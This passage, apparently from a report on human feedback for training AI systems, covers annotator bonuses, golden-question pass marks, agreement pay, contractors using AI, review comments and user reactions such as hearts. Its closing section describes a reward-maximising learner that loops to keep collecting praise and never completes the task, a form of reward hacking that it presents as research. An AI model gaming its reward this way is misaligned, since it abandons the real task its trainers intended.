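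The threat of dismissal gives annotators less reason to work carefully if they expect to lose the job however well they do it. One AI trainer wrote in an essay featured by Longreads that seven projects on four platforms had hired and dropped her between February and April 2026, always abruptly. Mercor replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change.

### When a bonus improves the work

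Ho and colleagues tested bonuses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Each worker earned a base payment of 50 cents. One group could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, a second group received the extra dollar regardless, and a control group heard nothing about a bonus. Both bonus groups found about 1.3 more mistakes than the control group. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

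It is odd that unconditional money bought better work. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers did not see any payment as unconditional, because a requester on Mechanical Turk can reject a task, which costs the worker the fee and damages their approval rating. The researchers therefore guaranteed some workers their base pay for finding a single mistake. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those with no guarantee. Ho and colleagues summarise the worker's calculation as

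expected gain = base pay × P(base pay) + bonus × P(bonus) − cost of effort

Both probabilities are the worker's own beliefs, and both rise with the quality of the work. The guarantee made base pay nearly certain at any quality, so it removed a reason to be careful. But in the same experiment, workers with a clear bonus target did about equally well with and without the guarantee. Requesters can therefore offer secure base pay along with a clear bonus target, rather than keep annotators afraid of rejection.

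The exact target mattered little within a broad range. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes helped by similar amounts, though the result for 25% was statistically weaker. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. A five-cent bonus had little effect. Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found.

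The effect also depended on the task.

| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more found per extra minute | About 1.3 more found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more right per extra minute | Better than every other pay scheme tested |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | No clear effect overall |
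| Transcribing accented speech | No clear link | No clear effect at any of three targets |

Workers already copied 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, which left little room for improvement. They transcribed only 75.4% of the speech correctly, but listening harder did not help people who could not understand the accent. Similarly, more effort would not help an annotator judge eviction law without a legal summary, so a bonus would only reward lucky guesses.

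Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting time against quality. If slower work is no better, a bonus probably won't help. The plot can be misleading, since slower workers may also be more skilled, and the evidence for this rule comes from only four tasks. But the requester in the tenant example already has the times and the lawyers' verdicts from its pilot, so the check needs no new data.

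A later experiment suggests that bonuses and base pay partly substitute for each other. UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* reports that Nur Kaynar and Auyon Siddiq asked 500 Mechanical Turk workers to find ten spelling mistakes in a newspaper excerpt. Workers earned the base payment for finding at least 25% of the mistakes and a bonus for finding at least 75%. With a low base payment, raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of workers who qualified for it from 21% to 36% in the largest group studied. With a base payment of $1, the share rose only from 34% to 37%.

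Each worker had a different combination of base pay and bonus, so these percentages appear to be estimates from the researchers' model rather than counts. By these figures, a dollar of base pay with a 10-cent bonus did nearly as well as low base pay with a dollar bonus. For a requester that already pays well, a larger bonus may add little. Even at the best rates, almost two thirds of workers missed the target, and many found no mistakes.

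Requesters rarely plan pay this closely. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. In 41 of them, the researchers mentioned base pay but no bonus. In most of the studies, the researchers gave no reason for the amounts they paid.

### How to word a bonus and price a wrong answer

The description of a bonus can change the work even when the amount stays the same. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016) paid 1,135 workers 50 cents each to label the main emotion in ten tweets, with a possible bonus of 10 cents. They described the condition for the bonus in six ways: answers had to show extra effort, be extremely accurate according to experts, have professors' approval, agree with other workers, be "more surprisingly common" than workers collectively predicted,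 or both agree with other workers and be novel.

On tweets with an obvious emotion, the wording of the bonus condition made no significant difference. On sarcastic or confusing tweets, workers agreed with one another most when they had to both agree with others and be novel, and least when they only had to show effort. The researchers based correctness on the workers' own most common labels, so the experiment shows more consensus, but not necessarily better readings of sarcasm. On that measure, the best wording clearly beat only the appeal to effort. The result still suggests that "make an extra effort" is a poor condition for a bonus, because it gives annotators nothing specific to do.

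A bonus scheme also sets a price on admitting doubt. For *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants judged answers with the help of AI-written explanations. They gained 10 cents for a correct response and lost 10 cents for an incorrect one, while "unsure" changed nothing. A participant who is right with probability p can expect to earn

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so even an answer given with 55% confidence earns more on average than "unsure". A requester that wants annotators to answer only when they are at least 80% confident would have to deduct four times as much for an error as it pays for a correct answer. Such a deduction is harsh, and it works only on annotators who have a bonus to lose. In this study, the bonus total could not fall below zero, which protected base pay but let annotators with no bonus guess without risk. A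 requester could avoid the large penalty by paying a small amount for a justified "unsure" on items that the material does not settle.

### Setting the pass mark on golden questions

A requester can base pay for accuracy on golden questions. Suppose a careful annotator is right on 95% of them. Another annotator guesses on 60% of items and judges the rest carefully, so their expected accuracy is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68

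With 20 golden questions, a careful annotator will sometimes fail by chance, and one who guesses will sometimes pass. How often each happens depends on the pass mark.

| Pass mark out of 20 | Careful annotator passes | Annotator who guesses on 60% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 18% |
| 17 | 98.4% | 8% |
| 18 | 92.5% | 2% |
| 19 | 73.6% | 0.5% |

A pass mark of 16 or 17 separates the two groups well. At 19, more than a quarter of careful annotators would fail, and they might reasonably conclude that working carefully isn't rewarded.

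The right pass mark also depends on the consequences of failing. If a weekly test only decides a small bonus, failing a careful annotator three times in a thousand is tolerable. But if one failure means dismissal, the small weekly risks add up, and even with a pass mark of 16, about one careful annotator in eight would fail at least once in a year. A requester should give a second test, or look at the failed items, before dismissing anyone.

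### Annotators who adjust to the test

The table treats each annotator's effort as fixed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models effort as a response to the contract. Each annotator has a level of commitment that the company cannot see. In one version of the model, commitment is the share of items the annotator judges properly instead of guessing, so the annotator in the example has a commitment of 0.4. In another version, commitment multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator who chooses the better answer 90% of the time at full commitment chooses it 75% of the time at half commitment and 50% at none.

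The company offers a binary contract, which means base pay plus a fixed bonus for passing a test on golden questions. Annotators know the terms and choose the level of commitment that best balances expected pay against effort. The company sets the contract with that response in mind.

In that case, adding golden questions helps less than one would expect. With the pass mark still at 80%, an annotator who guesses on 22% of items, and so has an accuracy of 85%, passes a 20-question test about 83% of the time and a 100-question test about 93% of the time. The longer test makes this amount of guessing less risky because the annotator's score is more likely to be close to their true accuracy, which is above the mark. If the company raises the mark on the 100-question test to 90%, this annotator would pass only about 10% of the time and a fully careful one about 99%. But annotators can again adjust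 how much they guess so that their accuracy is close to the new mark.

Liu and colleagues work out how fast the remaining uncertainty about who gets the bonus shrinks. If annotators never adjusted, it would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. When they do adjust, and the company tunes the contract to obtain the effort it wants, the uncertainty falls only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

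Going from 100 to 400 golden questions then cuts it by a little more than half. The result assumes that annotators dislike risk and can judge their chances precisely, which few people can do. It is most relevant to long projects, where annotators have time to learn what they can get away with.

Their companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares the binary bonus with pay that rises steadily with the measured score. Under the second scheme, the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut the loss to a quarter. Annotators also have no single threshold to stay just above, and one unlucky answer costs them a little money instead of the whole bonus.

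### Choosing the test items

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions. The correct answer should be highly certain, because when careful people disagree about a pair, a wrong answer is weak evidence of low effort. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will be careful only on the test items. To find such questions cheaply, the researchers score pairs with an existing reward model and keep those with the most certain scores. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. They suggest that experts then check the selected pairs.

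They tried this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Each annotator chose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were tests, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both tests right. For 45 annotators, the tests were ordinary pairs with a very certain answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

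| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking tests separated careful and careless annotators somewhat better, but the two gaps differ by about four points, which is less than a third of a question per person. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. One of the instructed tests was also confusing because it told people to select a response about humiliating a former partner online, when the main task was to choose the safer response. A person could therefore fail the test by doing the main task properly.

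Liu and colleagues suggest that the better tests may also encourage more careful work. The experiment measured how well the tests identify good annotators. It can't show whether the tests make annotators more careful, because everyone had golden questions and a bonus.

Both criteria also have drawbacks. Items with very certain labels tend to be easy, so an annotator who skims may get them right and still miss a wrong deadline in a long answer. If a reward model chose the items, annotators who share its biases will score well. Some golden questions should therefore contain a fault that experts have confirmed but that takes effort to find, such as one false date in a confident answer.

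### Checking annotators against their own answers

Many preference questions have no known answer to test annotators against, and the companion paper shows why an expert's opinion is a poor substitute. Suppose 60% of careful annotators would choose answer A, and an expert has a 60% chance of choosing it too. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who guesses on 60% of items agrees 50.8% of the time. That difference is too small to detect with any affordable number of checks. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per annotator, even under favourable assumptions. A company that could afford this every week could instead pay the experts to do the annotation.

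They propose repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues do to detect missing preferences, but use the results to estimate how carefully someone works. If η is the share of items an annotator judges carefully, and δ is how often a careful annotator still has no stable view and picks at random, then

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

When δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of their choices, and one who guesses on 60% of items repeats 68%. These figures are the same as in the golden-question example, so the same table of pass marks applies to 20 repeated items. Checking repeated items doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

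The advantage disappears when careful annotators often change their answers. If an annotator's preference is so weak that they reverse 37.5% of repeated choices, δ is 0.75 and the two repeat rates are 62.5% and 55%. Liu and colleagues assume values for δ rather than measuring it in annotators, so a requester would have to estimate it from people known to be careful.

The model also assumes that careless annotators guess at random, but if a bonus depends on answering repeated questions consistently, a careless annotator can earn it every time by always choosing the longer answer. Repeated questions are therefore safer as a private warning sign, alongside golden questions, than as the basis for pay.

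### How pay for agreement teaches people to guess the majority

Projects can also set pay without known answers by comparing annotators with one another. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) defines two versions, in which workers earn a bonus for matching either a randomly chosen colleague or the majority of the others. Honest work earns the most if everyone works carefully and the right answer is also the most common.

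In the earlier example of the tenant's question, suppose an annotator has checked the legal summary and knows that the long, warm answer B gives the wrong deadline, but expects 70% of colleagues to miss the mistake and choose B. If the bonus depends on matching one colleague, choosing B earns it 70% of the time and choosing the correct answer, A, only 30%. If it depends on matching the majority of five colleagues, the chances are about 84% and 16%. Annotators who catch the mistake and answer correctly are therefore the least likely to earn the bonus. If they choose B instead, kappa rises and the requester sees an apparent improvement.

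People respond to such incentives. In Gao, Mao and colleagues' *Trick or Treat* (2014), small groups played an online game in which each player privately received one of two kinds of candy and then reported which it was. In some versions, pay depended on how the players' reports compared. Under one of these rules, players earn an average of $0.91 each if everyone is honest, but $1.20 or $1.50 each if everyone always names the same candy. When the rules paid more for coordinating in this way, most players did so, and their reports no longer carried any information about the candy. Rules that made it unprofitable for everyone to give the same report stopped that form of coordination but did not lead to honest reports. When pay did not depend on other players, most people told the truth.

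The game made coordination easier than annotation usually does. Players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, saw summaries of one another's reports and knew that false claims were allowed. Annotators who work separately can't coordinate as directly, but they can settle on the same obvious cue, such as length or politeness, without communicating.

Some evidence favours agreement pay. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of fourteen incentive schemes. Four of them tied pay to performance, and of those four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers changed performance significantly. When careless clicking is the main problem and the right answer is easy to see, agreement pay may well do more good than harm.

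Paying more for matches on uncommon answers is a partial remedy. In the tenant example, a match on answer A would have to earn at least 2.3 times as much as a match on B for honesty to pay as well as dishonesty. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk with a related bonus. Workers who had seen a run of items with the answer 100 tended to overestimate the next one when its answer was 50, and extra pay for uncommon answers removed this shared bias. Economists have designed more than two dozen payment rules to encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers, but the experimental evidence for them is limited and generally weak, partly because the rules are hard to explain to participants.

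When annotators represent the public, a bonus for agreement discourages them from reporting views that differ from the majority's. Even when annotators apply a written standard, using disagreement to choose items for an expert to review, and paying according to the expert's verdict, works better than rewarding agreement.

### Annotators who let AI do the work

An annotator who has a chatbot at hand can save effort without guessing. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why ordinary pay for correct answers encourages this. A worker who wants to maximise their gain should accept the AI's answer whenever

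P(AI is right) ≥ P(worker is right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a correct answer pays six cents, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort that the worker values at one cent. A worker who would be right 85% of the time should accept advice from an AI that is right only 69% of the time. This is rational, not lazy, because the extra accuracy would earn the worker an average of 0.96 cents per answer, which is less than the effort is worth to them.

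Holstein and colleagues tested two remedies with 180 people who classified distorted photographs with AI advice. The standard scheme paid six cents for each correct answer. A static scheme paid three cents, plus three more if participants reached the correct answer by themselves, which led some to make worse decisions in pursuit of the bonus. A targeted scheme paid three cents, plus six more for correct answers participants reached by themselves, but only on items where the AI had low confidence. It reduced reliance on wrong advice and improved the combined performance of people and AI. Unlike a requester whose annotators work at home, the researchers controlled the AI and knew when participants had used it.

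Requesters usually forbid AI use instead. Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on contractors who judge and improve ChatGPT's answers. Internal documents obtained by 404 Media show that reviewers who checked other contractors' work were not allowed to use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. They were also not allowed to use AI detection tools, described as unreliable in one document. They had to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and they could not tell the contractor why they suspected AI use. One document indicates that projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

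Contractors' own accounts are the only evidence of how often they break the rules. One said they saw people using AI "all the time" and that many had lost their jobs for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, confirmed that it forbids using language models on projects and removes people once it has verified a violation. The documents do not include the number of dismissals, and Mercor did not provide it. No one has shown how much AI-written feedback reached OpenAI's models or how it affected them.

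Reviewers look for signs that an annotator used AI, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Keeping these signs secret makes them harder to evade, but a fast worker who naturally uses many dashes then can't answer a false accusation. Annotators who know the signs can edit them out and still submit the AI's judgement.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Golden questions would catch both habits quickly. Someone who chose at random would score at least 16 out of 20 about 0.6% of the time, and someone who always picked the worst answer would fail every clear item. But a contractor who recognised the golden questions could answer those correctly and deliberately pick the worst answer on the rest.

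Banning AI completely can also make labels less useful. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators labelled similar sets of comparisons under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and AI-generated notes on what mattered in each comparison raised the gain to 1.1 points. When annotators followed the full procedure, which included search engines and leading language models, the gain reached 3.2 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of search from that of AI help, but it shows that annotators with such tools can produce more useful labels. A requester could let annotators use AI to look up a tenancy deadline, have them record what they checked, and still require them to choose the better answer themselves.

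## Giving feedback to annotators and developers on their work

An annotator who fails a golden question may lose a bonus without learning what went wrong. The annotator needs a reviewer to read the label and explain the mistake, as experienced programmers do when they comment on a colleague's code before it enters a product.

Reviewers' comments vary in how specific and how emotional they are, and people often confuse the two. A specific comment identifies the item and what to change, while an emotional one expresses anger, disappointment or admiration. A comment can be either without the other, as these four responses to the same mistake show.

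| | Calm | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "A few of these need another look." | "This is sloppy, be more careful." |
| Specific | "Pair 48: answer B says 30 days, but the legal summary says 14." | "Pair 48: how could you possibly miss the 14-day deadline?" |

Rude comments are often vague, so a study that compares rude, vague comments with polite, detailed ones can't show whether the rudeness or the vagueness caused the harm.

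### Praise that carries no information

Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke (2026), in *Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing*, tested automated praise on more than 5,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Adena and Harke (2021) had set out the design in advance in *Complex tasks and motivating crowdworkers*. University-educated workers in the United Kingdom would each read a newspaper article about a natural disaster, rate the emotions it conveyed, and highlight passages such as death tolls. After each of four pages, one group would see praise such as "Great work!" or "Well done!" for 1.7 seconds, another would see thanks such as "Your work matters!", and a control group would see a blank page.

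The computer praised all workers except those who had just failed an attention check. How well they rated the article made no difference. The checks were very easy. In one, workers had to move a slider until the text turned green.

The experiment also varied the description of a bonus. For a short article, some workers read that they would earn up to £1.65 and lose 25 pence for each of three checks they failed. Others read that they would earn at least £0.90 and gain 25 pence for each check they passed. Both descriptions led to the same pay for the same answers.

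The praise, thanks and pay wording had little overall effect on motivation or performance, although praise raised job satisfaction and describing pay as a loss was somewhat more effective than describing it as a gain. It is unsurprising that praise did little for motivation or performance, since "Great work!" didn't tell workers what to do differently. The planned performance measures may also have missed changes in careful judgement, because they relied on the easy checks and on whether workers' answers matched the majority's.

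Requesters should also be cautious about the loss wording. Adena and Harke predicted that it would make workers more careful with answers someone could verify and less careful with the rest, which would be a problem for anyone collecting preferences, since those are hard to verify.

Workers who failed a check received a specific comment with the question, their answer and the correct one. Every group received these comments, so the experiment does not show whether they helped.

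Praise before the work starts can even reduce how much people do. In *How (not) to motivate online workers*, Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues invited 2,700 workers on Mechanical Turk to type out fragments of an old Latin text for ten minutes. Some first read a message that called them "a successful and diligent worker" with an impressive approval rate. Others read a request to submit at least 25 fragments. Simple messages like these could significantly reduce how much people typed, and had no significant effect on quality. Only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% could take part, so the compliment was true of everyone and gave them no new information.

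### When feedback makes work worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined the results of several decades of experiments. Feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it.

They explain this by where feedback directs people's attention, which can be to the details of a task, the effort it needs, or the person doing it. Feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task to the self. "The deadline in the second paragraph is wrong" directs an annotator's attention to the answer, while "you are careless" may leave them worrying about their job. By this account, praise such as "you are a brilliant annotator" has the same weakness, because it is also about the person.

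In a summary of the work, Anthony (2019) writes that feedback is likely to bring large gains when the task is familiar and the feedback helps people learn, shows them how far their work is from a standard, and does not draw their attention to themselves. Kluger and DeNisi write that the type of task also matters, in ways that researchers still understand poorly.

Criticism may harm motivation less than comparisons with praise suggest. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that people who received negative feedback were less interested in the task for its own sake, and felt less competent, than people who received positive feedback. The difference was much smaller when the comparison group had received neutral feedback or none, so part of the apparent harm of criticism is due to the benefit of praise. A reviewer who calmly corrects a label probably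 does little harm to the annotator's motivation.

### Harsh and vague comments on code

Researchers have studied feedback on code more closely than feedback on labels, because programmers' reviews leave a written record. In *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues, 2022), 93 software practitioners imagined that they had submitted two pieces of code and received a comment on each. One comment was constructive, meaning specific and considerate, and the other was destructive, meaning vague and inconsiderate. The researchers randomly chose which piece of code received which kind. They took the comments from real open-source projects. One destructive comment was "This is seriously obtuse", while a constructive one explained that a particular check for missing values was unnecessary.

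Participants answered on five-point scales, shown in the table as −2 to 2. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

| Reaction | Constructive | Destructive | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment is appropriate | 1.35 | −1.25 | 2.65 |
| The comment would help me improve the code | 1.34 | −0.47 | 1.48 |
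| The comment is valid | 1.41 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Motivated to continue the task | 1.11 | −0.13 | 1.25 |
| Motivated to continue with this reviewer | 1.14 | −1.16 | 2.39 |
| Motivated to continue with the project | 1.16 | −0.30 | 1.58 |

On average, participants still leaned towards accepting the destructive comments as valid, but they didn't think the comments would help them fix anything. Destructive comments drew 41 of the 50 replies that asked for more information, while constructive comments drew 42 of the 50 that accepted the criticism. A vague comment therefore takes more of the reviewer's time too, because someone eventually has to write the explanation.

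Women found the destructive comments less appropriate than men did and were less willing to keep working with the reviewer. Some participants preferred blunt wording, and one said it was easier to act on than "sugar-coated expressions". This is a good argument for being direct, which a reviewer can do without calling anyone's work obtuse.

Reviewers may not notice when they are being harsh. Among participants whose code others had reviewed in the past year, 22% had received inconsiderate criticism and 55% had received vague criticism, but only one participant admitted to writing an inconsiderate comment. The sample came from social media and local groups, so these percentages may differ elsewhere. Still, a requester who wants to know how its reviewers write should read their comments rather than ask them.

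The effects in the table are very large partly because people were predicting their reactions to an imaginary reviewer. The destructive comments were both vague and rude, so the experiment can't separate the effects of vagueness and rudeness.

### Separating tone from detail

The economist Liu (2025), in *Managing by Feedback*, separates the tone of feedback from whether it gives specific information the developer can act on. Language models labelled both in comments on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. "This is bad code" counted as negative but not toxic, while "What's wrong with you to write such bad code?" counted as toxic.

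Developers who receive toxic comments may differ from those who do not, so Liu looked at 3,457 teams that used software to assign reviewers at random. Some reviewers are habitually harsher than others, and in these teams chance decides who gets them. Liu measured each reviewer's harshness from their reviews of other developers:

harshness = toxic reviews of other developers / all reviews of other developers

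Liu then used differences in harshness to estimate how a toxic comment changes the new code a developer writes over the next four weeks, and did the same for positive and specific comments. The last column of the table shows the relative change in the share of new code that the team accepted.

| Comment received | Amount of new code | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 43% less | 13% lower |
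| Positive | No clear change | 6% higher |
| Specific | No clear change | 10% lower |

Respectful criticism did not significantly change the amount of new code, and it lowered the code's quality much less than toxic comments did. Reviewers can therefore avoid most of this damage by pointing out faults respectfully.

The result for specific comments weakens the case for them. Developers rewrote 49% more lines of old code after receiving one, and Liu suggests that this left less time for careful work on new code. The largest gains followed simple appreciation without any suggestions. Four weeks may be too short for developers to benefit from a lesson, and the acceptance rate for new code doesn't measure improvements to the code under review. Even so, an annotator who has to redo 30 old labels after detailed feedback will have less attention for the next batch, so a reviewer should ask for corrections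 only where they matter, and the requester should pay for the time.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than the 43% estimate of its size. Only about one comment in 500 was toxic, and moving from a mild reviewer to a harsh one raised a developer's chance of receiving a toxic comment by just 0.2 percentage points. The method scales up the effect of that small difference, and it assumes that harsh reviewers affect later work only through their toxic comments. Accounting for reviewers' seniority, activity and other feedback habits barely changed Liu's results, but a reviewer who insults people may also be unhelpful in ways the comments don't show.

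### What real reviews and interviews add

Random assignment mattered in Liu's study because a simple comparison could have suggested that toxic comments make developers write more code. Developers who had received such comments went on to write about 7% more code than others, probably because busy developers receive more comments of every kind.

Studies that only analyse the text of reviews are open to the same mistake, though they are good at showing how people write. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, read 1,545 emails about rejected changes to Linux, the open-source operating system. Most were purely technical. Two thirds of the rest contained incivility, most often frustration, name-calling or impatience. Incivility was not linked to particular people or topics, or to whether there was an argument, which suggests people could have made the same points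 politely.

People targeted by an uncivil comment most often responded by leaving the discussion. If an annotator did the same, a feedback project would lose their explanation of why a rule doesn't work. But the people in the study had also just had their work rejected, and the study doesn't show how many would have left after a polite rejection.

Tone is also hard for outsiders to judge. At a conference session, Ferreira and colleagues showed Linux contributors an email that two automatic tools had rated as negative. Half the participants considered it civil. The email's recipient, who was present, explained that the sender was a colleague of 20 years and not a native English speaker. A requester that screens reviewers' comments with software should have a person check the comments the software flags.

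Researchers have also tried to predict from the text alone which comments are useful. In Ahmed and Eisty's *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025), GPT-4o and a simple method based on word counts were among the most effective. An earlier study at Microsoft, which they cite, found that more than a third of review comments were not useful. Most research in this area counts a comment as useful if it led to a change in the code. By that definition, a pointless demand is useful if the developer complies with it. The same problem would arise if a requester judged its reviewers by how many labels they persuaded annotators to change.

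Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, had 20 software engineers review one another's code and then interviewed them about their reactions. After negative comments, the engineers said they reinterpreted the criticism, talked it through, avoided it or became defensive. They also read reviews by ChatGPT, which were less emotionally taxing but took more mental effort because they were long and sometimes missed the context. In a second round, engineers said that reviews were easier to process when they were clear, short and neutral in tone, and gave them something to act on.

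The 22 developers interviewed for Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalikli and Bacchelli's *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) regarded conflict as a normal part of reviewing and said it could improve the work if people resolved it constructively. Interviews with so few people can suggest why a comment fails, but they can't show how often this happens.

This evidence all concerns motivation, revision and cooperation. None of the studies trained a reward model on labels that people produced after receiving feedback, so they can't show whether better comments to annotators lead to better AI systems. Comments could even do harm. If a reviewer misreads the instructions and corrects 50 annotators accordingly, the annotators will agree with each other more, but a mistake that only some of them made before will become systematic.

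### Rewriting "this is sloppy, be more careful"

A useful correction identifies the item, the rule, the reason and the change the reviewer wants. In the table, the annotator has chosen an answer with a false deadline, and the developer has written code for the same tenant chatbot. Each column forms a complete comment when read from top to bottom.

| Part | To the annotator | To the developer |
|---|---|---|
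| Item | "In pair 48 you chose answer B, which says the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. The legal summary says 14." | "In `deposit_deadline`, line 42 fails if the tenant hasn't entered a moving-out date." |
| Rule | "Under version 1.3, a false statement that could cost the tenant money outweighs everything else." | "The specification makes that date optional." |
| Reason | "A tenant who relied on B would wait 16 days too long before asking for the money." | "Without it, the tenant sees an error page instead of an answer." |
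| Correction | "Please change your choice to A, and check deadlines against the summary before you compare style. If you read the summary differently, tell me." | "Please show the general rule when the date is missing, and add a test for that case. If I've overlooked a check elsewhere, point me to it." |

Neither comment describes the person. "Sloppy" may be untrue, since the annotator could have read both answers closely but used an older version of the legal summary. The invitation to disagree matters because the reviewer may be wrong.

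Explaining the reason for a correction takes an extra sentence, but it helps the annotator with cases the rule doesn't mention. An annotator who knows that the deadline matters because of the tenant's money can work out that a wrong fee matters too. For a slip that nobody is likely to repeat, the reviewer only needs to identify the item and give the correction. If a dozen annotators make the same mistake, the reviewer should stop writing comments and have the instructions changed.

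Praise can follow the same pattern. "You chose the shorter answer in pair 61 because the longer one invented a fee, which is what we need" shows the annotator what to repeat, unlike "Great work!" Liu's results suggest that plain appreciation can also help, at least when it comes from a colleague who has read the work.

This kind of correction suits annotators who apply the requester's standard or report facts. When annotators represent the public, a reviewer should comment only on their process, such as choosing before opening the second answer, and should not tell them that they preferred the wrong answer.

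A requester could test these comments on its own project. It could give a randomly chosen half of its annotators the full comment and the other half only a notice that the label was wrong, then compare the two groups on new golden questions in the next batch. With enough labels, it could also train a reward model on each group's work and test both models on pairs that experts had judged independently.

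## Using praise, complaints and clicks from users

Reviewers and annotators can argue about a label because they have read the same instructions, but chatbot users have no instructions for giving feedback. They press a heart or a thumbs down, or write "thanks" or "that's wrong", for their own reasons, and most don't react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand on Meta's AI chatbot receives a heart.

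Developers still want these reactions because they cost almost nothing to collect, come from the people the chatbot serves, and can reflect things an annotator can't know, such as whether the advice worked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

Suppose the tenant gives a thumbs up to answer B, the long, warm one with the wrong deadline. They may have clicked because they think the answer is correct, appreciate its kind tone or feel relieved. An annotator would have a legal summary to check the deadline against, but the tenant asked the chatbot because they had no such summary. The mistake may not become apparent until weeks after the click.

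A lack of feedback is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy users, and one of those 800 gets a heart. Meta's researchers recorded a message without a heart as a 0, so 799 satisfying answers would get the same label as the 200 unsatisfying ones. A reward model trained on such data learns which answers attract hearts, which depends heavily on the context. Hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

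### Why praise is not simply reward

Training treats a positive reaction as a quantity to increase, but people often use praise to tell a learner that it is on the right track. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who are teaching intend their feedback as a reward for the learner to maximize or as a message about its behavior. Participants trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each move, they could respond with anything from an electric shock to a few treats. The researchers scored these responses from −1 to 1, with scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5.

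A learner that maximises reward adds up the feedback it expects from a course of action, and counts later feedback a little less:

total = f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …

Here f is the feedback after each move and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the owner praises every step towards the house (0.5), ignores steps back (0) and gives treats at the door (1). A dog standing next to the door can earn 1 by going in, which ends the session. If it keeps stepping back and forward instead, it collects 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and so on, which is worth about 2.4 in total. A dog that maximises reward therefore never enters the house. The owner can fix this by scolding each step back (−0.5), because stepping back and then forward is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05. A learner that takes praise to mean "that was the right move" doesn't need this fix, because it works out the route and follows it into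 the house.

If people meant praise as a reward for the learner to maximize, they would avoid feedback that lets it gain praise by repeatedly returning to where it started. In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback containing at least one such loop, in which praise outweighed punishment. They were judging isolated moves by different dogs, so the researchers next had people train a single dog that improved from day to day. Participants praised the dog less as it improved but did not stop. The researchers checked one six-step loop, and its average net reward fell to about zero only after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days.

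In a third experiment, 180 people taught software learners that actually responded to their feedback. Learners that interpreted feedback as a message could master the whole task. Those that maximised it learned to stay on the path, but kept collecting praise for walking there instead of going into the house. Participants did not reduce that praise more for these learners than for the others. The two kinds of learner also differed in this way when the researchers drew them as preschool children.

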